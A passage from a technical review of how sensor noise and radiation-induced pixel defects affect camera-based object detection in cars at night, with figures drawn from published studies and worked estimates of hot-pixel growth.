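One of their exposure tests comes closer to night driving. At 10 lux, the detector found cars up to about 130 metres away with a 12-millisecond exposure, but only up to 35 metres at most with the two shorter exposures. The longer of those two, 0.12 milliseconds, collects as much light as 12 milliseconds would at 0.1 lux. A hundredfold loss of light therefore reduced the detector's range by at least about three-quarters, even though it was trained on images from the same simulated camera. Liu and colleagues did not separate the effects of shot noise,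 read noise and other errors.

In 2022, Li, Chan and colleagues, in *Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection*, took a broader view and classified 30 "noise factors". They use the term for anything that disturbs the camera's output, including dirt on the lens. As Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, explain, the classification has five groups:

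- differences between individual cameras, such as in dark current
- changes over time, such as ageing electronics
- wear and dirt from use
- the environment, including temperature and low light
- interactions with the rest of the car, such as an unstable power supply

Li and colleagues tested only two of the 30 factors on neural networks, obstruction and windscreen distortion, and neither is sensor noise. They found that the combined effect differed from the sum of the separate effects. The formula predicts the same for noise. With a margin of 2, two independent sources that each give s = 1 each cause 2.3% misses alone but 7.9% together, which is more than the 4.6% sum of their separate rates.

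Shahbeigi and colleagues propose a way to organise testing but report no experiments. They sort 22 factors into five groups, give each factor a few possible states, and generate combinations within each group, which yields grids of 12 to 108 situations. But dark current is in one group, and temperature and low light are in another, so a tester who kept to these grids would never try a camera with high dark current on a hot night, when noise is worst. Crossing all five grids would cover that case but would produce about 80 million situations. Radiation damage isn't on the list, though "ageing of electronics" might include it.

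### Adding noise to finished images

In most experiments, researchers simulate noise by downloading finished colour images, adding random numbers to the pixels and running the detector again. This takes little work, and the original labels remain valid.

In *The Impact of Noise and Brightness on Object Detection Methods*, Rodríguez-Rodríguez, López-Rubio and colleagues (2024) tested six versions of the YOLO detector and two of another detector, Faster R-CNN, on 5,000 images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They dimmed the images to as little as 10% of their original brightness and added one of four kinds of noise: Gaussian noise; uniform noise, in which all errors within a range are equally likely; Poisson noise, which imitates shot noise; and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white.

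More noise and less light both lowered mean average precision (mAP). Gaussian noise lowered it more in dim images, where the noise was comparable in size to the brightest pixel values. Small objects were hard to detect even without noise. With salt-and-pepper noise, mAP collapsed suddenly beyond a certain noise level, almost regardless of brightness. In one image, a detector found a clock only after the researchers dimmed it, which shows that degrading an image can occasionally help detection by chance.

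Rodríguez-Rodríguez and colleagues tested nonzero Gaussian noise levels from 2.5 to 22.5 grey levels on a scale of 0 to 255, although they note that most commercial sensors have read noise below 1. The tested levels may still be relevant to night driving, because gain amplifies read noise. If a camera raises its gain until 100 electrons count as white, read noise of 2 electrons becomes about 5 grey levels. Uniform noise was less harmful than Gaussian noise in their tests, but the uniform noise had a range of ±22.5, while the Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 22.5. The uniform noise's standard deviation was only about 13, so it may have done less damage because it was weaker.

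The same problem affects a larger benchmark. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Panoptic Segmentation for Automated Driving* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applied 19 kinds of degradation to 500 daytime street images from the Cityscapes collection. In panoptic segmentation, the network labels every pixel with a class and separates individual people and cars. Panoptic quality, scored here from 0 to 100, combines how many objects the network finds with how well it outlines them. The table shows results for one of the better networks, OneFormer with a Swin-L backbone, which scored 67.2 on clean images.

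| Degradation | Weakest | Middle | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 44.8 | 28.2 | 7.4 |
| Impulse noise (isolated wrong pixels) | 59.4 | 47.3 | 16.7 |
| Uniform noise | 54.7 | 50.2 | 47.4 |
| Poisson noise | 59.7 | 54.1 | 49.0 |
| Darkening | 63.4 | 60.2 | 52.5 |

The table tests Gaussian and Poisson noise at different strengths, so it doesn't show that Gaussian noise is far more dangerous than shot noise. The strongest Poisson setting adds errors averaging 15 grey levels, whereas the strongest Gaussian setting in the software that Wang and colleagues used has a standard deviation of about 97. Even the weakest Gaussian setting, at about 20 grey levels, is stronger than any Poisson setting, and its score of 44.8 is not far from the strongest Poisson result. The Poisson noise also has the same strength in dark and bright areas, so it isn't really shot noise. Wang and colleagues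 acknowledge that it is hard to link their Gaussian noise to real driving conditions.

They also applied each degradation separately, so the network never received images that were both dark and noisy, as real night images are.

### When the shortcut misleads

Equal noise at every pixel is a reasonable imitation of shot noise in a finished image, even though shot noise at the sensor grows with the signal. The ISP applies a tone curve, usually close to a square root, that brightens dark areas for display. The curve's slope falls with brightness at the same rate as shot noise rises, so the two effects cancel. If F electrons count as white, shot noise in the finished image has a standard deviation of about 1/(2√F) of full scale at every brightness.

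The noise levels in the first table can therefore be expressed as the number of electrons a camera counts as white. Noise of 0.05 corresponds to a camera with its gain turned up until 100 electrons count as white, noise of 0.1 to 25 electrons, and noise of 0.2 to about 6. The strongest Gaussian setting in Wang and colleagues' benchmark would correspond to fewer than 2 electrons, too few for anyone to expect a colour camera to work.

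Equal Gaussian noise is therefore reasonable for comparing networks on moderately lit images, provided that the tester chooses a realistic strength. It becomes misleading in several situations:

- **In dark areas.** Read noise and dark charge add to the shot noise there. For a pixel with 5 signal electrons, 4 dark electrons and read noise of 2, the total noise is 1.6 times the shot noise alone. The shortcut underestimates the noise where a person in dark clothing would be.
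- **After demosaicing and noise reduction.** Neighbouring pixels then share some of their errors. If four pixels each have a sensitivity of 1 and independent noise of 0.1, the score's standard deviation is 0.2. If they share the same error, it is 0.4, although each pixel is exactly as noisy as before.
- **When the network receives raw data.** Raw data has no tone curve to even out the noise. A pixel with 20 electrons has noise of 5.3 and one with 2,000 has noise of 45. Equal noise with the same average variance would be 32 for both, which is six times too much for the darker pixel.
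- **When the result has to apply to a particular light level.** A noise setting in grey levels doesn't specify how many photons the scene supplied.

A tester can instead work on raw data before the ISP, converting pixel values to electrons, reducing the signal, adding noise to match the shot and read noise of the darker scene, and then running the normal processing. Dividing the pixel values isn't enough, because it reduces the signal and the noise by the same factor. A pixel with 1,000 electrons has an SNR of about 32 from shot noise alone, and it keeps that SNR when its value is divided by 100. A pixel that collected only 10 electrons would have an SNR of about 3.

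*Making the Discrete Continuous* (Pais, Faccio and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to measure how person detection varies with the number of electrons per pixel. The images came from AODRaw, a collection of raw photographs taken with a Sony camera, and the detector had been trained on raw data. Performance on the real images was roughly constant at all light levels, but fewer than 100 of the 9,650 people in the test images averaged below 100 electrons per pixel, so the real images gave little evidence about performance in the dark. When the researchers darkened images of 500 well-lit people step by step, mAP fell from 30% at 1,000 electrons per pixel to 10% or less at 10, and the detector found nobody below 3.5.

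They also checked the synthetic images against real ones. They matched well-lit people with similar-sized people in real dark scenes, darkened the well-lit ones to the same level, and compared the detector's results. The mAP for synthetic and real images agreed within the error bars when the darkening included realistic noise, but not when it used simple division. Even with realistic noise, the match was imperfect under the strictest requirement for box overlap, perhaps because people draw less accurate boxes on dark images. This is good evidence for modelling noise in raw data, although they compared it only with plain darkening, not with Gaussian noise on finished images.

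These results roughly show how far a real network falls short of the ideal observer. With the sensor from the pedestrian example and a background 20% darker than the person, a person covering 160 pixels stands out by 6.1 standard deviations at 10 electrons per pixel. That is enough for the ideal observer to find them in most frames, even when it searches 10,000 places. At the same signal, the network's mAP had fallen by at least two-thirds. At 3.5 electrons, the ideal observer would need the person to cover about 600 pixels, or to be roughly 18 pixels wide and 35 high.

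Noise explains only part of that gap. Pais and colleagues left the gain unchanged in the step-by-step test, so the images also became much darker than the network's training images. A camera that raised its gain might do better. The score also falls when boxes fit loosely, and the Sony's noise differs from the example's. Still, the ideal observer's limit is too optimistic to use as a prediction.

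| Study | Sensor noise tested | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Simulated sensor noise, not separated by type | Night scenes; the effect of each noise source |
| Li and colleagues | None on networks, only obstruction and windscreen distortion | Shot, read and fixed-pattern noise |
| Rodríguez-Rodríguez and colleagues | Poisson, Gaussian, uniform and salt-and-pepper noise on finished images, with dimming | Demosaicing, the tone curve, row noise |
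| Wang and colleagues | Gaussian, uniform, impulse and constant-strength Poisson noise on finished images | Signal-dependent shot noise; noise and darkness together |
| Pais and colleagues | Shot and read noise on raw data | Separate tests of dark current, row noise and black-level error |

### Training with realistic noise

Training on noisy images can make the network less sensitive to noise, which lowers s without changing the camera. Ford and colleagues found that classifiers trained with Gaussian noise tolerated more of it on average before their error rate reached 1%. For cameras in the dark, it also matters how realistic the training noise is.

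The clearest comparison comes from *ELVIS*, in which Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained networks to outline and track objects in dark video. They simulated shot, read, quantization and banding noise (stripes along rows or columns), as well as blur, but not the patterns that demosaicing and compression create. In one version, they chose the strength of each effect at random within limits set by experts. In the other, a second network estimated the strengths from real dark videos.

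On real footage, the random version reached an average precision of 39.9% and the estimated version 54.5%. Three older noise models scored between 51.1% and 53.5%, so adding more types of noise with the wrong strengths was worse than using a simpler model. The test footage had only 250 labelled frames from five videos, so the small differences among the better methods may not be reliable. The gap of almost 15 points between the random and estimated versions is more convincing. On a larger and harder set of dark videos, the random version scored 4.7% and the estimated version 6.6%, both too low for a safety function.

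*Rawgment* (2022) supports the same conclusion for still images. Its method changes the brightness of the raw data before the ISP and accounts for the noise already there, so that a darkened image doesn't end up with too much or too little noise. Replacing a simpler augmentation with this one, with nothing else changed, raised average precision from 31.6% to 40.4% in one set-up with an ISP and from 42.1% to 44.0% in another.

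A carmaker can therefore get much of the benefit by measuring its own sensor's noise, as the EMVA and IEEE procedures allow, and training the network with those values. It needs separate footage from real nights for testing, because if the training and test images come from the same noise simulator, an error in the simulator won't show up in the results.

### Cleaning the image first

Denoising lowers σ but can also reduce the margin, so it helps only if it raises m/s. Averaging each block of four pixels halves independent noise. This may improve m/s for a wide coat, which keeps its contrast, but a leg one pixel wide loses half its contrast, which cancels the gain. *ILLRAW* (2026), a paper on detection in raw images, warns that denoising can remove fine structures, particularly in dark areas. A network trained on noisy images can also average neighbouring pixels in its own early layers, so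 a separate denoiser may add little.

Lin and colleagues trained a network directly on simulated dark video and compared this method with three programs that brighten and clean dark video before passing it to a network. On the five real videos, the three programs scored 46.7%, 55.9% and 57.3%, while the directly trained network scored 58.0%. On the harder set, the programs scored between 2.5% and 3.9%, and the directly trained network scored 6.7%. The researchers explain that the cleaning programs add artefacts and are designed to produce pleasing pictures, not the details a network needs.

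The best denoising program scored within a point of the full method on the five videos, so direct training has a clear advantage only on the harder set, where another AI model produced the reference outlines. The comparison also wasn't entirely fair to denoising, because the denoised images were fed to a standard pre-trained network. A network retrained on those images might have done better.

Liu and colleagues' simulation provides separate evidence that an image doesn't need to look good for a network to detect objects in it. In daylight, their detector performed equally well on normal images, images with extreme brightness curves and the unprocessed colour mosaic. They concluded that photographic quality measures are a poor guide to how well a detector will perform.

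Wang and colleagues found that two image-quality measures correlated strongly with panoptic quality, which seems to contradict the previous point. One of them, LPIPS, compares a degraded image with its clean original using the internal features of a neural network, so its correlation with another network's performance is less surprising. It also requires the clean original, which a car on the road doesn't have. An engineer can use such a measure to sort test images but still has to run the detector to find out whether denoising helps.

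Denoising can also help during training. Lin and colleagues trained their network with an added part that reconstructs the clean video, so that the internal features separate the scene from the noise. This improved average precision by 0.8 to 3.7 points on simulated dark video with the smaller networks. On the harder set of real videos, the gain was at most 0.8 points.

### Feeding raw data to the network

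Skipping the ISP preserves information that noise reduction and compression discard. It also keeps the noise independent between pixels, which makes it easier to model. But a network doesn't necessarily do better with raw data. *Raw or Cooked?* (2023) reports poor results from feeding raw images straight into a detector, but good results after adding any of three simple trainable operations. It bases its claim of better detection in low light on visual comparison of examples. In *Rawgment*, the new augmentation method reached 45.3% with an ISP and 32.8% without one.

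One likely reason is that raw values in a dark scene fall within a small part of the range, as *ILLRAW* points out, so the values for a person and the road differ very little. A tone curve spreads these values out. More recent designs therefore replace the ISP with a small processing stage trained together with the detector. *Dark-ISP* (2025) describes such a stage and reports better results than existing methods on three collections of dark raw images. This approach looks promising, but most of the evidence comes from developers testing their own designs on photographs.

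Raw training data is also scarce. Pais and colleagues note that labelled raw datasets have thousands of images, compared with a million in ImageNet. A network trained on one sensor's raw data may need retraining when the carmaker changes the sensor, because raw data bypasses the image signal processor (ISP), which would otherwise hide the difference.

### Combining frames

Adding frames collects more light. If four frames each give a pixel 20 signal electrons, 4 dark electrons and 2 electrons of read noise, the SNR of their sum is 7.6, twice that of one frame. A single exposure four times as long would give 8.0, because it adds read noise only once, but it would blur moving objects. *Optimizing camera exposure time for automotive applications* (Deegan and Jones) describes this conflict between SNR and motion blur as inherent to driving scenes.

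Software that combines frames can correct for motion between them, but the correction has to be accurate. At 30 frames per second, the first and fourth frames are 100 milliseconds apart. In a car turning at 20 degrees per second, the image from the 1,280-pixel camera described earlier shifts by about 43 pixels in that time. The pedestrian also moves separately from the background, and the software has to estimate both movements from the same noisy images.

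Liu and colleagues tested merging three frames with different exposure times, which extends the range of brightness an image can capture. On average, the network detected cars no better in the merged images than in a well-chosen single exposure. In one scene, a shiny white car in the centre made the camera choose too short an exposure, and the network missed a car in shadow that it found in the merged image. None of these studies measured how much merging frames to reduce noise would cut missed detections at night.

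## How radiation damages image sensors, and how fast

A defective pixel's error is the same in every frame, so adding frames together doesn't remove it. A new camera's correction map covers the defects present at the factory, but natural radiation creates more over the following years, even when the camera is off.

### Displacement damage

A fast neutron or proton can knock a silicon atom out of its place in the crystal, leaving an empty site called a vacancy. The displaced atom may knock out others. Most vacancies soon disappear. Theuwissen's *Influence of Terrestrial Cosmic Rays on the Reliability of CCD Image Sensors* (2005) puts the share that remains at about 2%. The remaining vacancies drift through the crystal until they are trapped, typically by an impurity atom, and form stable defects.

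In undamaged silicon, heat rarely gives an electron enough energy to break free. A defect provides a halfway step, so the electron can escape in two smaller jumps. The pixel containing the defect therefore becomes a hot pixel and remains one for the life of the sensor unless heat repairs the crystal.

Antonsanti, Virmontois and colleagues, in *Probing Dark Current Random Telegraph Signal*, measured how strongly such pixels leak. They exposed a commercial Sony sensor with 1.12-micrometre pixels, the one in the Raspberry Pi camera, to protons with an energy of 62 million electronvolts (MeV). The average number of damaging collisions per pixel is:

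μ = γ × V × d

V is the volume of light-sensitive silicon in the pixel. The displacement dose d is the energy per gram of silicon that goes into displacing atoms. The constant γ is 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ per cubic micrometre for each TeV per gram (a TeV is a million MeV), and earlier work found the same value in many sensor designs. For a volume of 1.28 cubic micrometres and the lowest dose in the experiment, 235 TeV per gram, μ is 0.007, so about 7 pixels in 1,000 had a damaging collision.

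The extra dark current in damaged pixels followed an exponential distribution, in which the share of damaged pixels that leak more than x electrons per second is exp(−x/ν). The mean, ν, was 4,000 electrons per second at 22 °C, after the sensors had rested for 36 weeks. In the 17-millisecond exposure of the pedestrian example, an average damaged pixel would collect 68 extra electrons, compared with 20 from the pedestrian's clothing. Three-quarters of the damaged pixels would add more than 20.

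Heat makes hot pixels much brighter. Their dark current is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and E is the activation energy, which determines how steeply the current rises with temperature. Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Variable Temperature Testing and Parameter Annealing Behavior*, measured an activation energy of 0.63 electronvolts for the hot pixels of a space-telescope sensor. Antonsanti and colleagues found 0.57 electronvolts for most of the blinking pixels in their sensor. Extrapolating to 60 °C with these values increases the 68 extra electrons to roughly 900 to 1,100.

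In Yang and colleagues' sensor, the share of hot pixels, defined as those with dark current above four times the average, rose from 7.1% at −40 °C to 31.9% at 0 °C. They probably used the same threshold at every temperature. Dark current rose more steeply with temperature in normal pixels than in hot ones, so the share should have fallen if they had recalculated the threshold at each temperature.

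### Total ionizing dose

Ionizing radiation frees electrons along its path. The resulting charge soon drains from the silicon, but some of the positive charge gets stuck in each pixel's insulating layers of silicon dioxide. Radiation also creates defects where the oxide meets the silicon, and these help electrons escape, as displacement defects do. Because the dose reaches every pixel, the image gets a brighter and noisier background rather than isolated dots.

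This damage is partly permanent. Much of the trapped charge escapes within days or weeks at moderate temperatures, while most of the boundary defects remain.

Engineers often state the dose in rad, and 1,000 rad (1 krad) is 10 joules per kilogram. Natural background radiation on the ground delivers less than 1 rad a year, so total ionizing dose hardly matters in a car. Antonsanti and colleagues irradiated their sensors with protons, which cause both ionization and displacement, and found no clear sign of ionization damage even at 90 krad. They left the sensors unpowered with all contacts grounded, which they say is usually not the worst case.

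Gamma rays mainly ionize atoms, but they can also displace them by setting fast electrons in motion. ISAE-SUPAERO's *Outstanding Paper Award 2025 NSREC* (2026) describes a prize-winning study of single defects that gamma rays created this way. Older laboratory methods could detect defects only in large numbers, but a modern image sensor can reveal a single defect because an undamaged pixel may leak less than one electron per second at room temperature.

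### Single-event effects

The bright spot that a charged particle leaves in a pixel lasts only one frame, because the next readout clears the electrons the particle freed. A particle travelling almost parallel to the chip leaves a streak. A particle can also flip a stored bit in the control circuits and corrupt the image until the sensor restarts. In rare cases, a particle triggers a short circuit called latch-up, which can destroy the chip.

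Thomas (2020), in *Detection and Analysis of Single Event Upsets in Noisy Digital Imagers*, counted bright spots in sets of 1,000 dark frames from ordinary cameras. A pixel qualified if it exceeded its own average by more than five standard deviations in one frame and stayed within four in the frames before and after. With 30-second exposures at ISO 3200 (a gain setting), three Canon cameras recorded between 0.0022 and 0.0069 of these events per second per square centimetre.

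*Automotive 3 μm HDR Image Sensor With LFM and Distance Functionality* (Velichko, Jasinski and colleagues, 2022) describes a 1.3-megapixel automotive sensor with 3-micrometre pixels. The pixels cover about 12 square millimetres, so at those rates the sensor would record one bright spot every 20 to 65 minutes of exposure.

Doubling the gain roughly doubled Thomas's counts, because weaker events then stood out from the noise. Between 24 and 1,088 metres above sea level, one camera's count rate rose almost eightfold, while the calculated number of neutrons rose only 2.4-fold. Thomas suggests that cameras register low-energy neutrons that other chips miss.

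*Use of CCD to Detect Terrestrial Cosmic Rays at Ground Level* (Saad Saoud, Moindjie and colleagues, 2014) uses measurements and simulations to attribute most of the cosmic-ray spots to low-energy protons and muons, which are charged particles. Protons increase faster with altitude than neutrons do, so they could also explain part of the steeper rise. But Thomas's count rose by nearly 80% in the first 50 metres, which is too steep for any cosmic-ray particle to explain. Differences between the sites, such as shielding by buildings or the temperature of the camera, probably contributed.

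Traces of radioactive elements in the camera's materials also produce spots. Saad Saoud and colleagues took their camera to an underground laboratory, where rock blocks most cosmic rays, and concluded that alpha particles from these traces matter at ground level.

### Pixels that blink

Some displacement defects switch between two states, probably because the atoms around them can settle in more than one arrangement. Each state produces a different dark current, so the pixel's dark current jumps when the defect switches. These jumps are the random telegraph signal. A pixel with two such defects can have four dark current levels.

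In Antonsanti and colleagues' sensor, the largest jump in each blinking pixel averaged 1,120 electrons per second at 22 °C, or 19 electrons in a 17-millisecond exposure. If a factory calibrates such a pixel in its low state, the pixel will read 39 electrons instead of 20 for the pedestrian's clothing when it later jumps to its high state. If the factory calibrates it in the high state, the correction will subtract 19 electrons too many when the pixel drops to its low state, and the clothing will appear almost black. Storing the average of the two levels would leave an error of about 10 electrons in either state.

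A short calibration can also miss the pixel's blinking. Antonsanti and colleagues took one image per second for almost three hours to find blinking pixels, and their method still missed many of the smaller jumps. Before irradiation, they found 8 blinking pixels among 2.25 million. The lowest proton dose raised the number to about 14,000, and the highest to almost 116,000, or 5.1% of the pixels.

Larger pixels are more likely to blink because each contains more silicon for radiation to damage. Antonsanti and colleagues found that 0.6% of their 1.12-micrometre pixels blinked, while a similar dose in an earlier study by another team made 39% of 11-micrometre pixels blink. When Antonsanti and colleagues grouped their small pixels into 12-by-12 blocks, each with nearly the same volume of silicon as one large pixel, 57% of the blocks contained at least one blinking pixel.

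### Sensors on a shelf, in the air and underground

Theuwissen investigated why image sensors develop hot pixels in storage, in a self-funded study run from his basement in Bree, Belgium. The sensors were CCDs, an older design that passes charge from pixel to pixel towards a shared output. He took dark images with each sensor at 60 °C, using 20-millisecond exposures, and compared them pixel by pixel with earlier ones. Those settings are close to the working conditions of a car camera on a warm day.

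He first looked for a cause in the sensor's surroundings. The cover glass, package, adhesives, storage foam and shipping box made no difference, and 3 millimetres of lead shielding didn't help. He then sent sensors to places with more or less cosmic radiation and kept others in Bree for comparison.

| Location or journey | Duration | New hot pixels per day, compared with Bree |
|---|---|---|
| Shelf in Bree, near sea level | Measurements over 4 years | Reference |
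| Amsterdam to Tokyo and back by air, twice | About 1 day per round trip | About 100 times as many |
| Rotterdam to Tokyo and back by sea | 80 days | About the same, with slightly fewer bright ones |
| Jungfraujoch, Switzerland, at 3,450 m | 3 months | About 10 times as many bright ones and 5 times as many faint ones |
| Laboratory in Mol, Belgium, 250 m underground | 3 months | 10 to 1,000 times fewer bright ones, almost as many faint ones |

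One day of flying produced as many new hot pixels as about 100 days on the shelf. The two flights were months apart and gave very similar results. The sea voyage shows that travel and handling weren't responsible. Theuwissen attributes the slight drop on the ship to its route around South Africa, which took it through latitudes with less cosmic radiation.

He argues for neutrons by comparing these ratios with the calculated numbers of each kind of particle. Neutrons are 9 times as common at the Jungfraujoch as in Bree and 118 times as common on the flights, close to the observed factors of 10 and 100. Protons would give factors of 20 and 616, and muons 2 and 4. A mixture of protons and muons doesn't fit either, because one that gave a factor of 10 on the mountain would give about 275 in flight.

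The neutron explanation doesn't fit the faint defects as well. Storing sensors underground blocked almost all cosmic rays, yet faint hot pixels appeared there nearly as often as in Bree. Theuwissen suggests that new defects at the boundary between the silicon and its oxide slowly raise the dark current, which also increases the differences between pixels. He doesn't identify what creates these defects.

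Cosmic rays must still contribute, since faint defects increased fivefold on the mountain. If cosmic rays caused a little under half of the faint defects in Bree, a tenfold increase in radiation would produce that fivefold rise, and underground storage would cut the total by the same fraction. Such a reduction would look small on Theuwissen's plot of the rates, which uses a logarithmic scale covering five powers of ten.

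Later experiments used neutron beams, which can deliver many years' worth of cosmic-ray neutrons in under an hour. *Ageing effects on image sensors due to terrestrial cosmic radiation* (Theuwissen, Horemans and Nampoothiri, 2011) reports that beam tests corroborated the sea-level results. Swanson and Filo of Kodak also concluded from beam tests that cosmic rays are the main cause of new bright pixels. They found that alpha particles from a sensor's cover glass can do permanent damage too. Theuwissen saw no effect from the glass, but the amount of radioactive impurities may vary between types of glass.

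### How heat repairs some of the damage

At higher temperatures, vacancies and displaced atoms move more easily and can recombine, which removes the defect. This process is called annealing. *Temporal Image Forensics* (Jöchl and Uhl, 2025) summarises a second series of experiments, in which Theuwissen stored sensors for several weeks at temperatures from 60 to 180 °C. At 180 °C, no new bright hot pixels appeared, but faint ones appeared faster than at room temperature. At 85 °C, far fewer bright ones appeared, and faint ones appeared at about the normal rate. Heating damaged sensors to 110 °C for 24 hours removed nearly all the defects.

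Milder heat repairs less of the damage. Yang and colleagues kept their irradiated sensor at 0, 30 and 50 °C for 96 hours each. Average dark current fell clearly at 30 °C but little further at 50 °C, and the differences between pixels hardly shrank at any of the three temperatures. The team attributes hot pixels mainly to clusters of defects, as do Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), who tested sensors with 10 MeV protons. Clusters may need more heat to repair than single defects.

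A camera behind a sunlit windscreen may get hot enough for some annealing to occur. It could then develop hot pixels more slowly than a camera kept in a cool garage, although its existing hot pixels would be brighter on a hot day. None of these experiments tested the temperature cycles of a parked car. Baking a finished camera at 110 °C could also damage its plastic parts and adhesives.

### A growth law from ordinary cameras

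Theuwissen's experiments show how damage depends on place, but not how it depends on pixel size. Chapman, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Hot Pixel Characteristics for 7 to 1.3 micron Pixels*, studied that question with consumer cameras. Their empirical law gives the number of new hot pixels per year per square millimetre of sensor:

D = 10ᴬ × Sᴮ × ISOᶜ

S is the pixel width in micrometres. Meneses (2021) lists the constants in *What Creates Noticeable Defects on Digital Imagers?*, a thesis from the same research group at Simon Fraser University.

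| Sensor type | A | B (pixel width) | C (gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMOS | −1.13 ± 0.26 | −3.05 ± 0.25 | 0.505 ± 0.081 |
| CCD | −1.849 ± 0.22 | −2.25 ± 0.17 | 0.687 ± 0.086 |

For CMOS sensors, which modern cars use, the rate therefore rises roughly as the inverse cube of pixel width and the square root of gain. Halving the pixel width raises it about eightfold, and quadrupling the gain doubles it.

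The constants in the table come from interchangeable-lens cameras with pixels of 5 to 10 micrometres. The group later added phones and obtained nearly the same CMOS values (−1.12, −3.15 and 0.522). Meneses lists nine Canon models released between 2003 and 2013, with pixels from 4.29 to 7.38 micrometres, and four phones with pixels from 1.12 to 1.55 micrometres. Automotive pixels of 2.1 or 3 micrometres fall between the phones and the Canon models, so applying the law to them means interpolating across a range with no data.

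To find hot pixels, the group took pictures in darkness at exposures from 1/125 of a second to 4 seconds. The software discarded pixels darker than a threshold, usually 5% of saturation. For each remaining pixel, it fitted a straight line to brightness against exposure time and counted the pixel as hot if the line's slope or starting value was more than three times its error.

This method may explain the surprisingly steep dependence on pixel size. Neutrons hit a square millimetre of silicon equally often whatever the size of its pixels, and Antonsanti and colleagues found about the same damage per unit of volume in small and large pixels. But a smaller pixel holds fewer electrons, so a leak of a given size fills a larger share of it and passes the 5% threshold more easily. Higher gain has the same effect, which would explain why the rate depends on ISO even though a gain setting can't damage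 silicon.

If this explanation is right, the law predicts visible defects rather than physical damage. It should then level off for very small pixels, once nearly every defect exceeds the threshold. Phone images are also noisy, so some of their apparent hot pixels may be noise.

In an independent check, Jöchl and Uhl took pictures in the dark with eight cameras in three sessions over about 17 months. The growth in defects only partly matched the law. For one Nikon, the law predicted a rate of 3, but they measured 14 between the first two sessions and 9 between the last two. Two Pentax cameras showed no new defects at ISO 3200, probably because their software hid them. The measured rates also changed with the exposure time and the threshold.

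### How many hot pixels in a camera's lifetime?

For 3-micrometre pixels at ISO 400, the law gives 0.054 new hot pixels per square millimetre per year. The 1.3-megapixel automotive sensor, with an area of 11.7 square millimetres, would therefore gain about 0.63 a year, or 9 in 15 years. At ISO 3200, which is more relevant to night driving, 27 would be visible after 15 years.

Shrinking the pixels from 3 to 2.1 micrometres triples the rate of new hot pixels per square millimetre. If the number of pixels stays at 1.3 million, the sensor has only half the area, so the total rate rises by about 45%. But carmakers usually shrink pixels to fit more of them. A sensor with 8.3 million pixels of 2.1 micrometres would gain about 87 hot pixels in 15 years at ISO 400.

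An aircraft camera that flies 3,000 hours a year spends 125 days in the air. By Theuwissen's ratio, each of those days does as much damage as 100 days at sea level, so the damage from a year of flying equals that from 12,500 days, or about 34 years, at sea level.

| Sensor | Use | New hot pixels in 15 years, ISO 400 | ISO 3200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 megapixels, 3 µm | Road, near sea level | 9 | 27 |
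| 8.3 megapixels, 2.1 µm | Road, near sea level | 87 | 250 |
| 1.3 megapixels, 3 µm | Aircraft, 3,000 hours a year | 330 | 940 |
| 8.3 megapixels, 2.1 µm | Aircraft, 3,000 hours a year | 3,000 | 8,700 |

These are order-of-magnitude estimates. If the errors in the three constants are independent, the first figure could be between about 4 and 21. Jöchl and Uhl quote an alternative set of constants, which gives 14. Even 8,700 hot pixels would be only 0.1% of the larger sensor's pixels, although the ISP can spread each one into its neighbours, as the next section explains.

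**Exposure and temperature.** A car camera exposes each frame for at most 33 milliseconds, while the law is based on exposures of up to 4 seconds. A hot pixel collects about 1/120 as much dark charge in 33 milliseconds as in 4 seconds. But based on Antonsanti and colleagues' activation energy, a sensor at 85 °C leaks roughly 50 times as much as one at 22 °C, so heat could cancel much of that reduction. Many hot pixels also have a fixed offset that shows at any exposure time. Jöchl and Uhl cite two studies in which 56% and 78% of the hot pixels had one.

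A vision system that is sensitive to 20 extra electrons would have more defective pixels than one that tolerates extra signal up to 5% of saturation, the threshold usually used for the law.

A car kept at 1,100 metres would encounter about 2.4 times as many neutrons as one at sea level. The aircraft figures assume a long-haul route at about 10 kilometres and fairly high latitude, so a helicopter or low-flying drone would suffer much less damage. The flight ratio comes from CCDs, although Theuwissen argues that this kind of damage occurs in any silicon sensor.

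The law is based on Canon cameras that are at least 13 years old. Current sensors often isolate pixels with deep trenches and have much lower dark current, which makes each new defect easier to notice. Antonsanti and colleagues warn that the higher concentrations of added impurities in the newest small pixels may strengthen electric fields inside the silicon, which would increase the leakage from a defect. A manufacturer could replace much of this guesswork with a neutron-beam test of the actual sensor at its working temperature.

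### Road, flight, orbit and nuclear plant

Proton tests represent conditions in orbit, where sensors receive far more damage than on the road or in an aircraft.

| Environment | Main radiation | Main effect on the sensor | Scale of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Neutrons from cosmic rays | A slow increase in hot pixels | About 0.6 a year for the 1.3-megapixel sensor at ISO 400 |
| Long-haul flight | The same neutrons, about 100 times as many | A faster increase in hot pixels | About 22 a year for that sensor with 3,000 flying hours |
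| Orbit | Mainly protons | Hot and blinking pixels, with higher dark current overall | 0.6% to 5.1% of pixels blinked after Antonsanti and colleagues' proton tests |
| Nuclear plant | Gamma rays, plus neutrons near a reactor core | Higher dark current overall, plus scattered defects | Depends on dose rate; gamma rays also create single defects, according to ISAE-SUPAERO |

To convert a proton test into years in orbit, an engineer needs to know the orbit, the shielding and the level of solar activity. Test beams also deliver radiation much faster than a sensor would receive it in space. Antonsanti and colleagues delivered their lowest dose in about 6 minutes, and when they spread it over an hour, the results were practically the same. That supports quick tests, but both exposures were far shorter than a mission, during which defects have years to anneal.

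At an illustrative 100 rad per hour, a nuclear robot's camera would reach a total dose of 90 krad in about 37 days. The proton test showed no clear ionizing-dose effect at that level, but this is only weak reassurance because the robot's camera would be switched on while it absorbed the dose.

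## What defective pixels do to images and to vision systems

According to the growth law in the previous section, an 8.3-megapixel car camera gains about 250 visible hot pixels in 15 years at ISO 3200, or 0.003% of its pixels. So few defects matter mainly because the image signal processor (ISP) calculates each finished pixel from several raw ones, so a single wrong value can alter dozens of finished pixels unless the camera corrects it first.

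### One hot pixel on its way through the ISP

The average damaged pixel in the proton tests collected 68 extra electrons in a 17-millisecond exposure at 22 °C. Under a red filter, in the middle of the pedestrian's dark clothing, such a pixel would read 88 instead of 20.

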